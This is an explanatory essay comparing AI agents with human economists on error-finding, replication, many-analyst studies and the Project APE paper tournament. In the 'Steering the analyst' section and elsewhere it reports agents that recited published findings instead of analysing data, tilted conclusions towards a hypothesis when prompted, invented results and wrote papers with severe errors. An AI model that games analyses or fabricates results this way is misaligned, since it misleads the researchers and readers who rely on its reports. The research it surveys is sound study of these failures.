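More recent models find many more errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested old and new models on the same benchmark of errors in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with a single error. Models find a smaller share when a paper has several errors, as real papers often do.

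Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare AI systems only with each other. In the AI Replication Games, human-only teams missed most of the known errors, but they had just one day and spent part of it on other tasks. The 99% figure would put AI far ahead of these teams if the tasks were comparable.

The economist Michael Wiebe ran a smaller test that is closer to real work. Wiebe had found ten problems in a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti on whether inventors are more productive in larger technology clusters. In *Can AI do replications?*, Wiebe gave AI systems the paper and the relevant code for each problem and graded their answers out of ten. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.8 and GPT-5.4 5.9. Refine, a commercial service for reviewing papers, averaged 2.3, but it isn't designed for checking code and Wiebe couldn't direct it to a particular result.

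All three found that the code failed to sort the data by city before calculating changes over time, so some "changes" were differences between cities. The models had more trouble with mistakes that involved several files or a misunderstanding of the method. They also missed different things. GPT-5.4 caught a set of variables missing from a regression, while GPT-5.2 overlooked it despite having noticed it earlier. Taking the better of the two GPT answers for each problem would have raised the average to 7.2.

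Wiebe, the human in this comparison, automatically gets ten out of ten because the test consists of problems Wiebe had already found. A fair comparison would need another economist to look for the same flaws without knowing about them. The test also pointed the models to each faulty part of the paper and did not measure how often they would criticise correct code.

False alarms become important when AI checks thousands of papers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated workflow run on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

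This does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong, because a single discrepancy among an article's many numbers, even in an appendix, is enough to flag it. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used have an average of 296 numbers in their tables. If a workflow wrongly flagged one number in 200 at random, it would flag 77% of papers with that many numbers, even if none contained an error. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower, but we can't tell from the total of 3,460.

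The clearest advantage of AI here is scale. No human team has checked the same packages, and doing so would cost about $1.6 million at the average of $365 per study that Brodeur and colleagues give for leading journals. The workflow also tested how much the results of 1,908 articles depended on individual observations. The inventors of this check had demonstrated it on nine articles. In 963 of the 1,908, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, which makes those results fragile but not necessarily wrong.

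In a smaller exercise, the number of problems found depended heavily on how serious a problem had to be to count. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report by *The Economist*, which worked with Refine to check 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a human reviewer looked over them for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

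### When the published result is wrong

Most reproduction tests use the published result as the answer key, but a result can be reproducible and still be wrong. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports coding errors in about 25% of the Institute for Replication's 110 articles, even though most of the articles were reproducible. That figure excludes minor problems such as missing packages.

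An agent that has the original code will usually repeat any mistake in it and get full marks, but one that has only a description of the methods can lose marks for doing the analysis correctly. Moretti's paper describes an analysis of the logarithm of citations, but the code first adds 0.00001 to the number of citations. This gives enormous weight to whether a patent has any citations, and according to Wiebe it reverses the sign of the estimate. An agent that followed the text and handled uncited patents more sensibly could get the opposite sign, which would earn an E on Kohler and colleagues' scale.

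Brady and Finnigan's paper has a simpler error, a misprint that gives one coefficient two stars for statistical significance, although its test statistic of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's rules. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that every reproduction gets that cell wrong, so the highest possible score is 71 out of 72. Some papers don't have a fixed answer. For example, Moretti's code merges files in a way that produces a different dataset each time it runs.

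SocSci-Repro-Bench excludes misprints and unstable results by keeping only numbers that the code reproduces every time. This doesn't remove coding errors, because faulty code usually gives the same wrong answer on every run.

Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high. If 5% of the answers are wrong, an agent that makes no mistakes scores 95%, while one that copies every mistake in the key scores 100%. A human researcher who notices a bug and fixes it also loses marks, so a comparison between people and AI could favour whichever side checks the code less carefully.

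Lists of known errors have a similar weakness because they are rarely complete. Son and colleagues counted every problem the models reported that wasn't on their list as a false alarm, and thought it very unlikely that the models had found real errors outside it. That assumption was reasonable for the weak models of 2025, but is much riskier for models that can find errors the authors and reviewers missed. In Wiebe's test, GPT-5.2 pointed out that Moretti had filled in missing years for some inventors without recalculating the size of their clusters. Wiebe called this helpful, although it was not one of the mistakes the question was meant to test.

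## How can AI and human analysts be compared when there is no single right answer?

Graders can check a reproduction against a published number, though that number is sometimes wrong, but they have no such number when analysts choose their own methods. Researchers have instead compared the spread of estimates from repeated AI runs with the spread from many human teams using the same data. In the 2026 studies, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the typical human estimate, and fewer were extreme than among the human teams. The agents' analyses therefore resemble accepted practice, but that doesn't make them equally good, because most of the people may be wrong and a hundred runs of one model can all make the same mistake.

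### Many teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, many teams independently test the same question on the same data. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question Brady and Finnigan had already studied. The teams used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should provide things like jobs, housing and health care. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and 8 of 72 teams concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

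Each team had to decide whether "immigration" meant the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving, which countries and years to include, and which survey answers to combine. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that observable characteristics of the teams, such as their members' experience, explained only 4% of the variation in their results.

Two other studies of this kind have become test material for AI. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In the Finance Crowd Analysis Project (Menkveld and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. The spread between teams was about as large as the standard error of a single team's estimate.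 Menkveld and colleagues call this spread the "nonstandard error", and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for it.

The finance project took about 27 person-years, which Gao and Xiao value at $2.7 million. Anyone who can get the data and instructions can now give agents the same task and compare their results with the existing distribution of human results, without paying for the human work again.

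One drawback is that the human results are public. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that in early trials with the football data, some agents recited the published findings instead of analysing the data. The distribution of human results is also fixed at the time the teams did the work, before any of these agents existed.

### Measuring the difference between two spreads

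Suppose five human teams and five AI runs estimate how many percentage points a programme added to employment.

| | Estimates | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | −1, 1, 3, 5, 12 | 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| AI runs | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3 | 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 |

The median is the middle estimate, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The medians are identical, but the human interquartile range is four times as wide. If the human estimate of 12 were 1,200 instead, the medians, the interquartile ranges and everything else in the table would stay the same.

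The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares the two whole distributions. For any value x, let H(x) be the share of human estimates at or below x, and A(x) the share of AI estimates at or below x. The distance is the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |H(x) − A(x)|

At x = 1, two of the five human estimates are at or below x and no AI estimate is, so the gap is 0.4. At x = 3, both shares are 0.6, so the gap is zero. At x = 4, the shares are 0.6 and 1, so the gap is 0.4 again. No other value gives a larger gap, so D = 0.4. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

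With only five estimates on each side, a distance of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only complete separation would be. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the number of estimates is also reported.

### Agents and economists on the DACA programme

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner, Gallegos and many co-authors, 2025) describes a study in which 146 research teams estimated how DACA affected the probability that eligible people work full-time. DACA is a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally and protects them from deportation. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. At first the teams designed their own studies, then they all had to use the same research design, and finally they also received data that the organisers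 had already cleaned.

The interquartile range of the human estimates was 3.1 percentage points in the first task, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute the surprising increase in the second task largely to teams that did not fully follow the prescribed design. The interquartile range of the sample sizes, however, fell from 295,187 people in the first task to 29,144 in the second and practically zero in the third.

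In April 2026 the economist Serafin Grundl reported on three AI systems doing the same three tasks: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the AI and human medians were generally similar, but the human estimates had wider tails. Repeated runs of the same model sometimes produced estimates with opposite signs, according to *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a blog post from RM Compare, a company that sells assessment software.

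Marginal Revolution suggests that the narrower AI tails might mean fewer hallucinations. RM Compare argues that the human tails are also where an unusual but correct analysis would appear. Both could be right, and we can't tell from the estimates alone. In the second task, some of the human spread may also have come from teams that departed from the instructions. An agent that followed them would then have narrower tails even if its judgement were no better.

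Grundl also had AI models rank the work. Each reviewer ranked 300 groups of submissions, each made up of the code and write-ups from one human team and the three AI systems. On average, all three reviewers (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) ranked Codex with GPT-5.4 first and the human researchers last. A bias towards the reviewer's own model can't explain that order, since Opus ranked its own model's work third and Gemini had no entry. But language models may tend to rank reports written by language models higher, so this ranking is weaker evidence of quality than a ranking by economists would be.

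### Different methods, similar estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues tested how well agents could reproduce Brady and Finnigan's paper when given five different levels of information. At the lowest level, agents had little more than the question and the data, so they had no indication of which of many defensible models Brady and Finnigan had run.

For the open-ended version, Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared them with 20 randomly chosen teams from Breznau's 73. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates (about 53 per run) and Codex produced 359 (about 18 per run), while the human teams averaged 16. Effort varied a lot between runs of the same agent. Three Codex runs stopped after two specifications, and one Claude Code run tried 107.

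The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between each agent's estimates and the human ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Survey outcome | Claude Code and humans | Codex and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Income differences | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Old age | 0.18 | 0.31* |
| Housing | 0.21* | Not significant |
| Health | 0.35* | Not significant |
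| All items combined | 0.38* | 0.35* |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents' estimates are broadly in line with the human ones, which is fair for most outcomes. But the asterisks marking statistical significance are a poor guide to how closely the estimates match. Claude Code's distance of 0.24 on income differences isn't significant, but its smaller distance of 0.21 on housing is. The standard test also assumes that every estimate is independent, whereas Claude Code's 1,058 estimates come from only 20 runs, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

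Similar distances can also hide a difference that readers would notice. Of the human researchers' models, 22% showed a significant negative effect of immigration and 19% a significant positive one. The shares were 23% and 16% for Codex, and 19% and 4% for Claude Code. Someone who read only Claude Code's significant results would think the evidence mostly showed a negative effect.

The agents built their models differently from the human teams. Claude Code's main specification usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving, which none of the 342 human models did. A quarter of the human teams used multilevel models, which treat people as grouped within countries and years, but Codex never did. No agent model matched any human model on all 174 recorded choices. The human choices came from the original study's records and the agents' choices from their code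 and output. That difference could by itself prevent some exact matches, but even the closest pair shared only about 74% of its choices.

This is some evidence against the fear that AI will reduce research to one standard method. It is weaker evidence that agents would reach human-like estimates on their own, because Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents search the web without restriction, and the 73 teams' results have been public since 2022.

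### Similar medians, different distributions

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on the finance project's data 158 times, without web access. To check whether the model had memorised the published study, they gave it the first half of several of the study's paragraphs. It could not complete them, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

The table shows the estimated yearly trends in percent, with the human figure first and the AI figure second.

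| Trend in | Median | Interquartile range | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 / −0.2 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 27.3 / 7.5 |
| Realized spread (traders' profit margin) | 0.0 / −0.2 | 7.5 / 8.4 | 28.4 / 25.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 / −3.7 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 0.1 |
| Realized spread on client trades | 0.1 / −0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 27.1 / 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 4.1 | 2.5 / 120.2 |
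| Clients' relative trading revenue | 0.0 / 1.0 | 21.4 / 4.5 | 248.5 / 11.5 |

Huang and colleagues report markedly lower dispersion for AI than for people. This holds for only three of the six trends by interquartile range, but for five of the six by the wider range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. AI therefore differs from people mainly in having fewer extreme estimates, although it had far more of them on market orders.

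Some of the extreme human estimates are plainly mistakes or artefacts. One team estimated that the realized spread on client trades changed by −6,275,383% a year. An estimate like that doesn't reflect unusual insight into futures markets, so narrower tails are an improvement at least in this case.

Similar medians can hide large differences between AI and human results. For the trend in clients' share of volume, the medians are only 0.4 points apart, yet the two distributions differ more than any other pair on the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails than Kolmogorov–Smirnov does. Nearly all the AI runs gave the same answer, −3.7%, while the human teams' answers were spread around a slightly different value. Five of the six pairs of distributions differ significantly.

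Huang and colleagues traced the differences to particular choices. GPT-5.2 usually fitted a straight line to the data over time, while people were more evenly divided between that and other methods. It rarely removed outliers or excluded unusual trading periods. Because the data are confidential, the model also had to write its code from a description without seeing them, a handicap the people did not have.

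Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Although the agents could explore the data for themselves, about 85% still did nothing about outliers. However, 86% worked with daily data, which GPT-5.2 hardly ever chose, so a habit that seems common to AI in one study may be specific to one model.

All 150 agents estimated the trend with a regression line. Gao and Xiao (2026) point out in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that 58% of the human teams in the finance project had used relative changes, averaging the percentage changes from each period to the next, while none of the agents did. However, the instructions asked for an average change per year in percentage points, which may have steered the agents towards a regression. The human teams also had different data and mostly different hypotheses. But Huang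 and colleagues got a similar result on the original data, which makes the pattern more believable.

The agents disagreed about what to measure. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5%. Both results are correct because the price of a share rose over the decade. The choice of measure explains 95% of the variation in the 150 answers, and the interquartile range among agents that made the same choice was at most 0.25 points. The disagreement comes from an ambiguous question, so we can infer little from it about anyone's skill.

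### Steering the analyst

In Breznau's data, human teams with anti-immigration views reported somewhat more negative effects of immigration on support for social policy, averaging −0.013 standard deviations against −0.001 for neutral teams. Alizadeh and colleagues tried to create the same bias in AI agents by telling them that they believed immigration strongly reduces this support. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates stayed almost the same.

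A more direct instruction had a much larger effect. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis. Claude Code then concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 ordinary runs. Its estimates barely changed, with the share of significantly negative ones rising from 19% to 26%. Codex went from 3 supportive conclusions to 5.

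Claude Code mostly did this by not committing in advance to a rule for reaching a verdict. In ordinary runs, 11 of its 20 plans stated such a rule, for example requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. Comparing only the estimates would not have revealed this, but a benchmark could also check whether each conclusion follows from a rule written beforehand, and that question has a right answer. Nobody gave human teams the same instruction, so we can't tell from these results whether people would have resisted it better.

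Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result by varying only the agents' stated beliefs. They gave some agents a pro-immigration persona and others an anti-immigration one, and told all of them to analyse the survey data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views.

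Differences in design probably explain most of the conflict between these two studies. Miao and colleagues compared opposite personas, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one persona with none. Each of Miao's agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) had to fit 100 models in ten rounds and report just one, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate a run produced. Miao's two personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. For example, one agent accepted a negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support, while an agent with the opposite persona decided that differences between countries were distorting much the same association.

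Reviewers had trouble detecting the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of 160 reports across four research topics. A majority of three human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training passed 78% of a sample of 40. The reviewers read summaries and agreed with each other only modestly, so these pass rates don't prove that the analyses were sound. The reviewers also saw only the model each agent had chosen, so they couldn't see the alternatives.

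Bertran and colleagues made the same point with almost 5,000 runs of four older models on three datasets, including the football one. They varied the instructions from sceptical to openly encouraging a search for supportive results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, even though every run had to estimate the same quantity. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs, and more than half of the runs in the two conditions that encouraged the search, for problems such as invented results. The shift remained among the runs that passed.

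A comparison between AI and human analysts therefore also tests the wording of the AI's prompt. An agent with a neutral prompt and a professor with a strong opinion about immigration work under different conditions, and the difference could favour either of them.

### Does a similar distribution mean equally good work?

In the example with five estimates on each side, suppose the true effect of the programme is 3 points. The human estimates are then wrong by 3.4 points on average and the AI estimates by 0.6, so the AI is much more accurate. Now suppose the true effect is 12 points, and the human outlier was the only team to notice a flaw in the data. The average errors become 8 points for people and 9 for AI. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.4 in both cases because its calculation doesn't use the true effect.

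In the finance project, the typical human choice of averaging percentage changes is doubtful. If a market measure goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, it has not changed overall, but the percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25%. This upward bias is larger for more volatile series, and the percentage change can be enormous when a value is close to zero. An agent that avoids this method will differ from most human teams and will probably be closer to the truth.

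Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human distribution an "AI error", but they take no position on which side is right and accept that some AI errors may undo human ones. Menkveld (2026) likewise writes that treating humans as the gold standard "can be debated". Restricting the comparison to better researchers doesn't solve the problem, since they learn the same conventions as everyone else. When Huang and colleagues used only the eight human entries that ranked highest on credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings, the gap between AI and people hardly changed.

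The opposite danger is that AI runs agree because they share a blind spot. Suppose every run of a model has the same error b, and the runs also vary randomly around it with standard deviation s. If you average n runs, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/n

With b = 2 and s = 1, a single run has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to 4.01, and more runs cannot bring it below 4, even though the tight cluster of answers would look like strong evidence.

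In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents running the same model tended to make the same choices. For market efficiency, all 50 agents running Opus 4.6 chose variance ratios, which compare price movements over shorter and longer intervals. Of the 100 running Sonnet 4.6, 87 chose autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement predicts the next. On this choice, running Opus 50 times gave no more information than running it once. Gao and Xiao also tested 35 Codex agents, 34 of which measured trading volume in shares. A benchmark that used only Codex would have found near-unanimous agreement, with an interquartile range of 1.7 points instead of 10.7, and missed the ambiguity that the Claude agents exposed. Using models from several companies helps, though they may still share some blind spots.

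After reading reviews from other AI models, 42% of the 150 agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Each agent then saw the five top-rated reports, which were divided on how to measure volume. Most agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and most that had used shares switched to dollars. On price impact, where four of the five reports used the same measure, 99% of the agents ended up using it, so their agreement came from copying those reports.

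One alternative is to judge the analysts' choices directly. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices for each of ten published papers and another rate them before anyone saw a result. The second agent rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers, it rated the authors' own main choice invalid. Such ratings, if applied equally to people and AI, would not penalise an analyst for making unusual choices. However, they depend on the rater, and Gao and Xiao caution that researchers can reasonably disagree with them.

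Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a result is with an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses of the immigration data were among the most extreme 5%. People may have reported selectively, or they may have used good methods that the agents never tried. In the second case, a low m-value would count against the analyst who got it right.

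Comparisons are safer when they use data for which the answer is known. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that their true effect on attitudes to welfare was zero. Agents with opposing personas still reported effects that differed by 0.008 on average, and this gap is an error regardless of what most researchers would have found. Only agents analyzed the shuffled data, so it is unclear whether human teams with equally strong views would have done better.

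## Can AI produce a whole empirical paper as good as a published one?

In the many-analyst studies, the organisers supplied the question and usually the data. Writing a whole paper also means finding a question worth answering. The largest test of that is Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Between January and April 2026, APE's agents wrote 1,000 economics papers. An AI judge usually rated published papers above APE's, and a later AI check found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000. A handful may be as good as a typical paper in a leading journal, but most fall well short. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the stronger models of late 2026.

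### How APE writes a paper

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 is the agent that does most of the work, according to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*. It starts by proposing research questions about the effect of a policy, such as a tax, a subsidy or a new law, and other AI models rank the proposals. The agent then writes a research plan. SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, a summary of the project's public archive, notes that the plan goes into the archive with a timestamp before the analysis starts, so outsiders can check that the agent didn't write it to fit the results.

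Next the agent downloads public data, for example from the US Census Bureau. If the data aren't available, it has to switch to another question. It writes and runs the analysis in R, then drafts the paper. Other models review the argument, any formal theory, the tables and figures, and the prose, and write referee reports like a journal's. The agent then revises the paper in response to the reviews. Eleven models from seven companies take part in ranking, reviewing and judging. The system also scans the code for made-up data and tests whether the results can be reproduced. A paper that fails these checks starts the tournament with extra losses.

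About three quarters of the papers use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. If employment rose by 3 percentage points in a state with a new subsidy and by 1 point in its neighbours, the estimated effect is 2 points. The estimate is right only if employment would have risen equally in both without the subsidy.

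People had some influence on the papers, at least at first. Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), a February blog post, found that each paper's folder included a user's answers about the policy area, the method, whether to use modern or historical data, and how adventurous to be. Yanagizawa-Drott said at the time that every paper needed at least some initial human input. The heavy use of difference-in-differences may therefore partly reflect what people asked for.

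### The tournament

A language model judges each finished paper against other papers, one pair at a time. The other papers include APE papers and human papers published in 2025 and 2026 in two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The judge isn't told which papers AI wrote. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, because it may favour whichever paper comes first. Since spring 2026 the judge has been Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. The organisers chose a model from a different company than Claude's so that it wouldn't favour its own writing.

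The judge is instructed to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible methods (even if the result is null) and openness about limitations, and to penalise failed placebo tests and shallow analysis. These criteria are sensible, but a judge that only reads the paper can't tell whether the code did what the text describes.

In April the project was running about 50 contests a day. At that rate, pairing every AI paper with every human one would take more than two years, so APE estimates each paper's quality from a limited number of contests. It uses TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for games. TrueSkill gives each paper a mean skill μ and an uncertainty σ, which shrinks as the paper plays more contests. The probability that paper A beats paper B is

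P(A beats B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²) )

Here β is how much a paper's performance varies between contests, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. By default in TrueSkill, a new paper starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17.

Suppose a human paper has a mean of 30 and an AI paper has a mean of 20, both with an uncertainty of 2. The square root is then about 6.5, and 10 divided by 6.5 is about 1.53, so the human paper has a 94% chance of winning. If it wins, its mean rises by only about 0.08 and the AI paper's falls by the same amount, because that result was already likely. If the AI paper wins, its mean rises by 1.2 to 21.2, and the human paper's falls to 28.8.

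APE ranks papers by μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that stops a paper from reaching the top through one or two lucky wins. The two papers in the example would score 24 and 14, and a new paper scores zero. The formula also lets a paper climb simply by being in more contests. If the human papers have been in more contests on average, the ranking exaggerates their lead.

The latest available standings comparing AI papers with human ones are from 13 April 2026. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) collected the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones.

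| Average score | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSkill (μ − 3σ) | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| Elo | 1743 | 1263 |

In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. By the standard formula, a paper with the average human rating would beat one with the average AI rating 94% of the time, but *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers won only 82.9% of their contests.

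One possible reason is that some matches were between two human papers. Each of these produces one human win and one human loss, which pulls the human win rate towards 50%. If a quarter of the human papers' matches were against other human papers, a 94% win rate against AI papers would become an overall win rate of about 83%. The AI papers also vary in quality, so some were much harder to beat than average.

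In February, the project's website gave the AI papers a 3.5% win rate against human ones. By April, human papers were winning 82.9% of their contests. If all of those contests were against AI papers, the AI win rate had risen to about 17%. However, the February judge was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the archive then held only 264 papers. The new judge may rate AI papers more favorably. To find out whether the AI papers improved, one judge would have to compare both sets with the same human papers.

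### Ideas and execution

To find out why the AI papers lost, Li scored ideas and execution separately for 912 AI papers and 41 human ones. To isolate the idea, Li had a language model condense each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words that gave the question, the gap in existing research, the method and the claimed contribution, but no results.

Two other models, which Li and two colleagues had trained on past publication decisions, then placed each idea in one of four tiers, from "limited" to "exceptional". The measure of idea quality is the probability the models assigned to "exceptional", which averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers.

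The two models used the scale very differently. One gave human papers an average of 60.5% and AI papers 30.9%, while the other gave them 33.8% and 2.1%. The 16.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that 16.5% of the AI papers had exceptional ideas. Both models rated human papers higher, and that result is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

The models' ratings of economics papers may also be unreliable, because Li and colleagues trained them mainly on management and organisational research. The top tier is meant for ideas that suit the five most prestigious economics journals. One model put 30 of the 41 human papers (73%) there, although only nine came from such a journal. The other 32 came from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, which belongs one tier lower by the models' definitions. The same model put 23% of the AI papers in the top tier, so it may have rated both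 groups too highly, or the polish that published introductions acquire over years of seminars and refereeing may have raised the human papers' ratings.

To assess execution, Li had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each full paper and score six aspects from 1 to 5. Human papers averaged 4.38 overall and AI papers averaged 3.84.

| Aspect | Weight | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for a causal effect | 25% | 4.41 | 3.69 |
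| Statistical methods | 20% | 4.24 | 3.71 |
| Robustness checks | 20% | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| Data quality | 15% | 4.85 | 4.03 |
| Explaining the effect and how far it applies | 10% | 4.20 | 3.32 |
| Writing | 10% | 4.88 | 4.58 |

Robustness checks are the only aspect without a statistically significant difference, and AI has an advantage there because running another twenty specifications is easy for an agent. The AI papers scored lower on data quality partly because APE's agents can only use public data, whereas economists often get permission to use confidential tax or hospital records. An economist restricted to public data would probably score lower too. The AI papers did worst at explaining why an effect occurs and whether it would hold elsewhere.

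Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the gap and execution for 29%. Li divides each gap in average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups, which gives 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, so ideas make up 71% of the total. But that doesn't mean better ideas would close 71% of the gap in the tournament. Across the papers, tournament rank had a correlation of 0.40 with the execution score and only 0.22 with the idea score. The first correlation is probably strengthened by the fact that the same Gemini model produced both the rankings and the execution scores. Even so, an APE paper with a much better idea might not win many more contests.

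Only seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of the human papers would be expected to do so if the two qualities were unrelated, and Li found almost no correlation between them across the whole sample. Another 69 AI papers beat the bottom quarter of human papers on both measures, but not the median on both. So a few AI papers looked competitive with work in leading journals, but someone would have had to pick them out from hundreds of weaker ones.

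### Crowded and sparse fields

Zampa investigated whether AI papers do better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. Zampa converted abstracts into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Each APE paper was then compared with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A paper is in a crowded field if the 100 abstracts nearest to it are very close. A paper on minimum wages would probably have much closer neighbours than one on beekeeper licensing.

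Among AI papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in crowdedness was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), which is less than a tenth of the average gap between human and AI papers. Among human papers, the same increase was associated with a rating 11 points higher (−34 to 56).

Zampa suggests that agents work better where their training data contain many examples to follow. That fits with Li's finding that ideas are the weaker part of AI papers. The pattern could also come from the judge, a language model that may find familiar topics more convincing, but Zampa argues against this explanation because the human papers show no similar pattern.

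That argument is weak because there are only 41 human papers. The human interval easily includes 45, and the difference between the human and AI patterns is statistically significant for the TrueSkill scores but not for Elo. *The Economist*, in an article that Cowen quotes, wrote that humans performed at the same level regardless of the size of the literature, but the data can't establish that. The human papers had also all passed the same demanding selection. If papers on obscure topics had to be unusually good to get into these journals, selection would hide any disadvantage from working in a sparse field.

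### Severe errors

In February the project planned to produce 1,000 papers and have people evaluate them. By September, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote that skilled labour cost too much for people to review them all, so they had scanned the whole collection with AI instead. According to the article in *The Economist*, none of the 1,000 papers was free of errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. Some of these severe errors invalidated a paper's headline result.

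These papers had already gone through APE's own reviews, so AI reviewers early in the year either missed most of the severe errors or failed to get them fixed. Judging finished papers in a tournament has the same weakness. Outside economics, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories also found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that the results highlight the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

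*The Economist* compared the 842 with its check using Refine, in which one in ten papers from the top five journals had a grave error. Chance can't explain the difference between 84% and 10%, since even with only 100 papers the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 5% to 18%. But *The Economist* warns that the two exercises aren't directly comparable.

One reason is that the checkers defined errors differently. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott use their own codebook of errors, and nothing indicates that "severe" in the APE audit means the same as "grave" in Refine's. The human reviewer in Refine's check could also have dismissed false alarms. Even for published work, the choice of check can change the result a lot. Schwartz and colleagues, who counted any discrepancy, flagged 78% of articles.

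The published papers had also been through more selection and revision. The APE audit covered everything the system produced in four months, while the top five journals reject most submissions, and authors usually spend years revising the papers that get in. A fairer comparison would use economists' first drafts, or only the APE papers that passed an equally strict selection.

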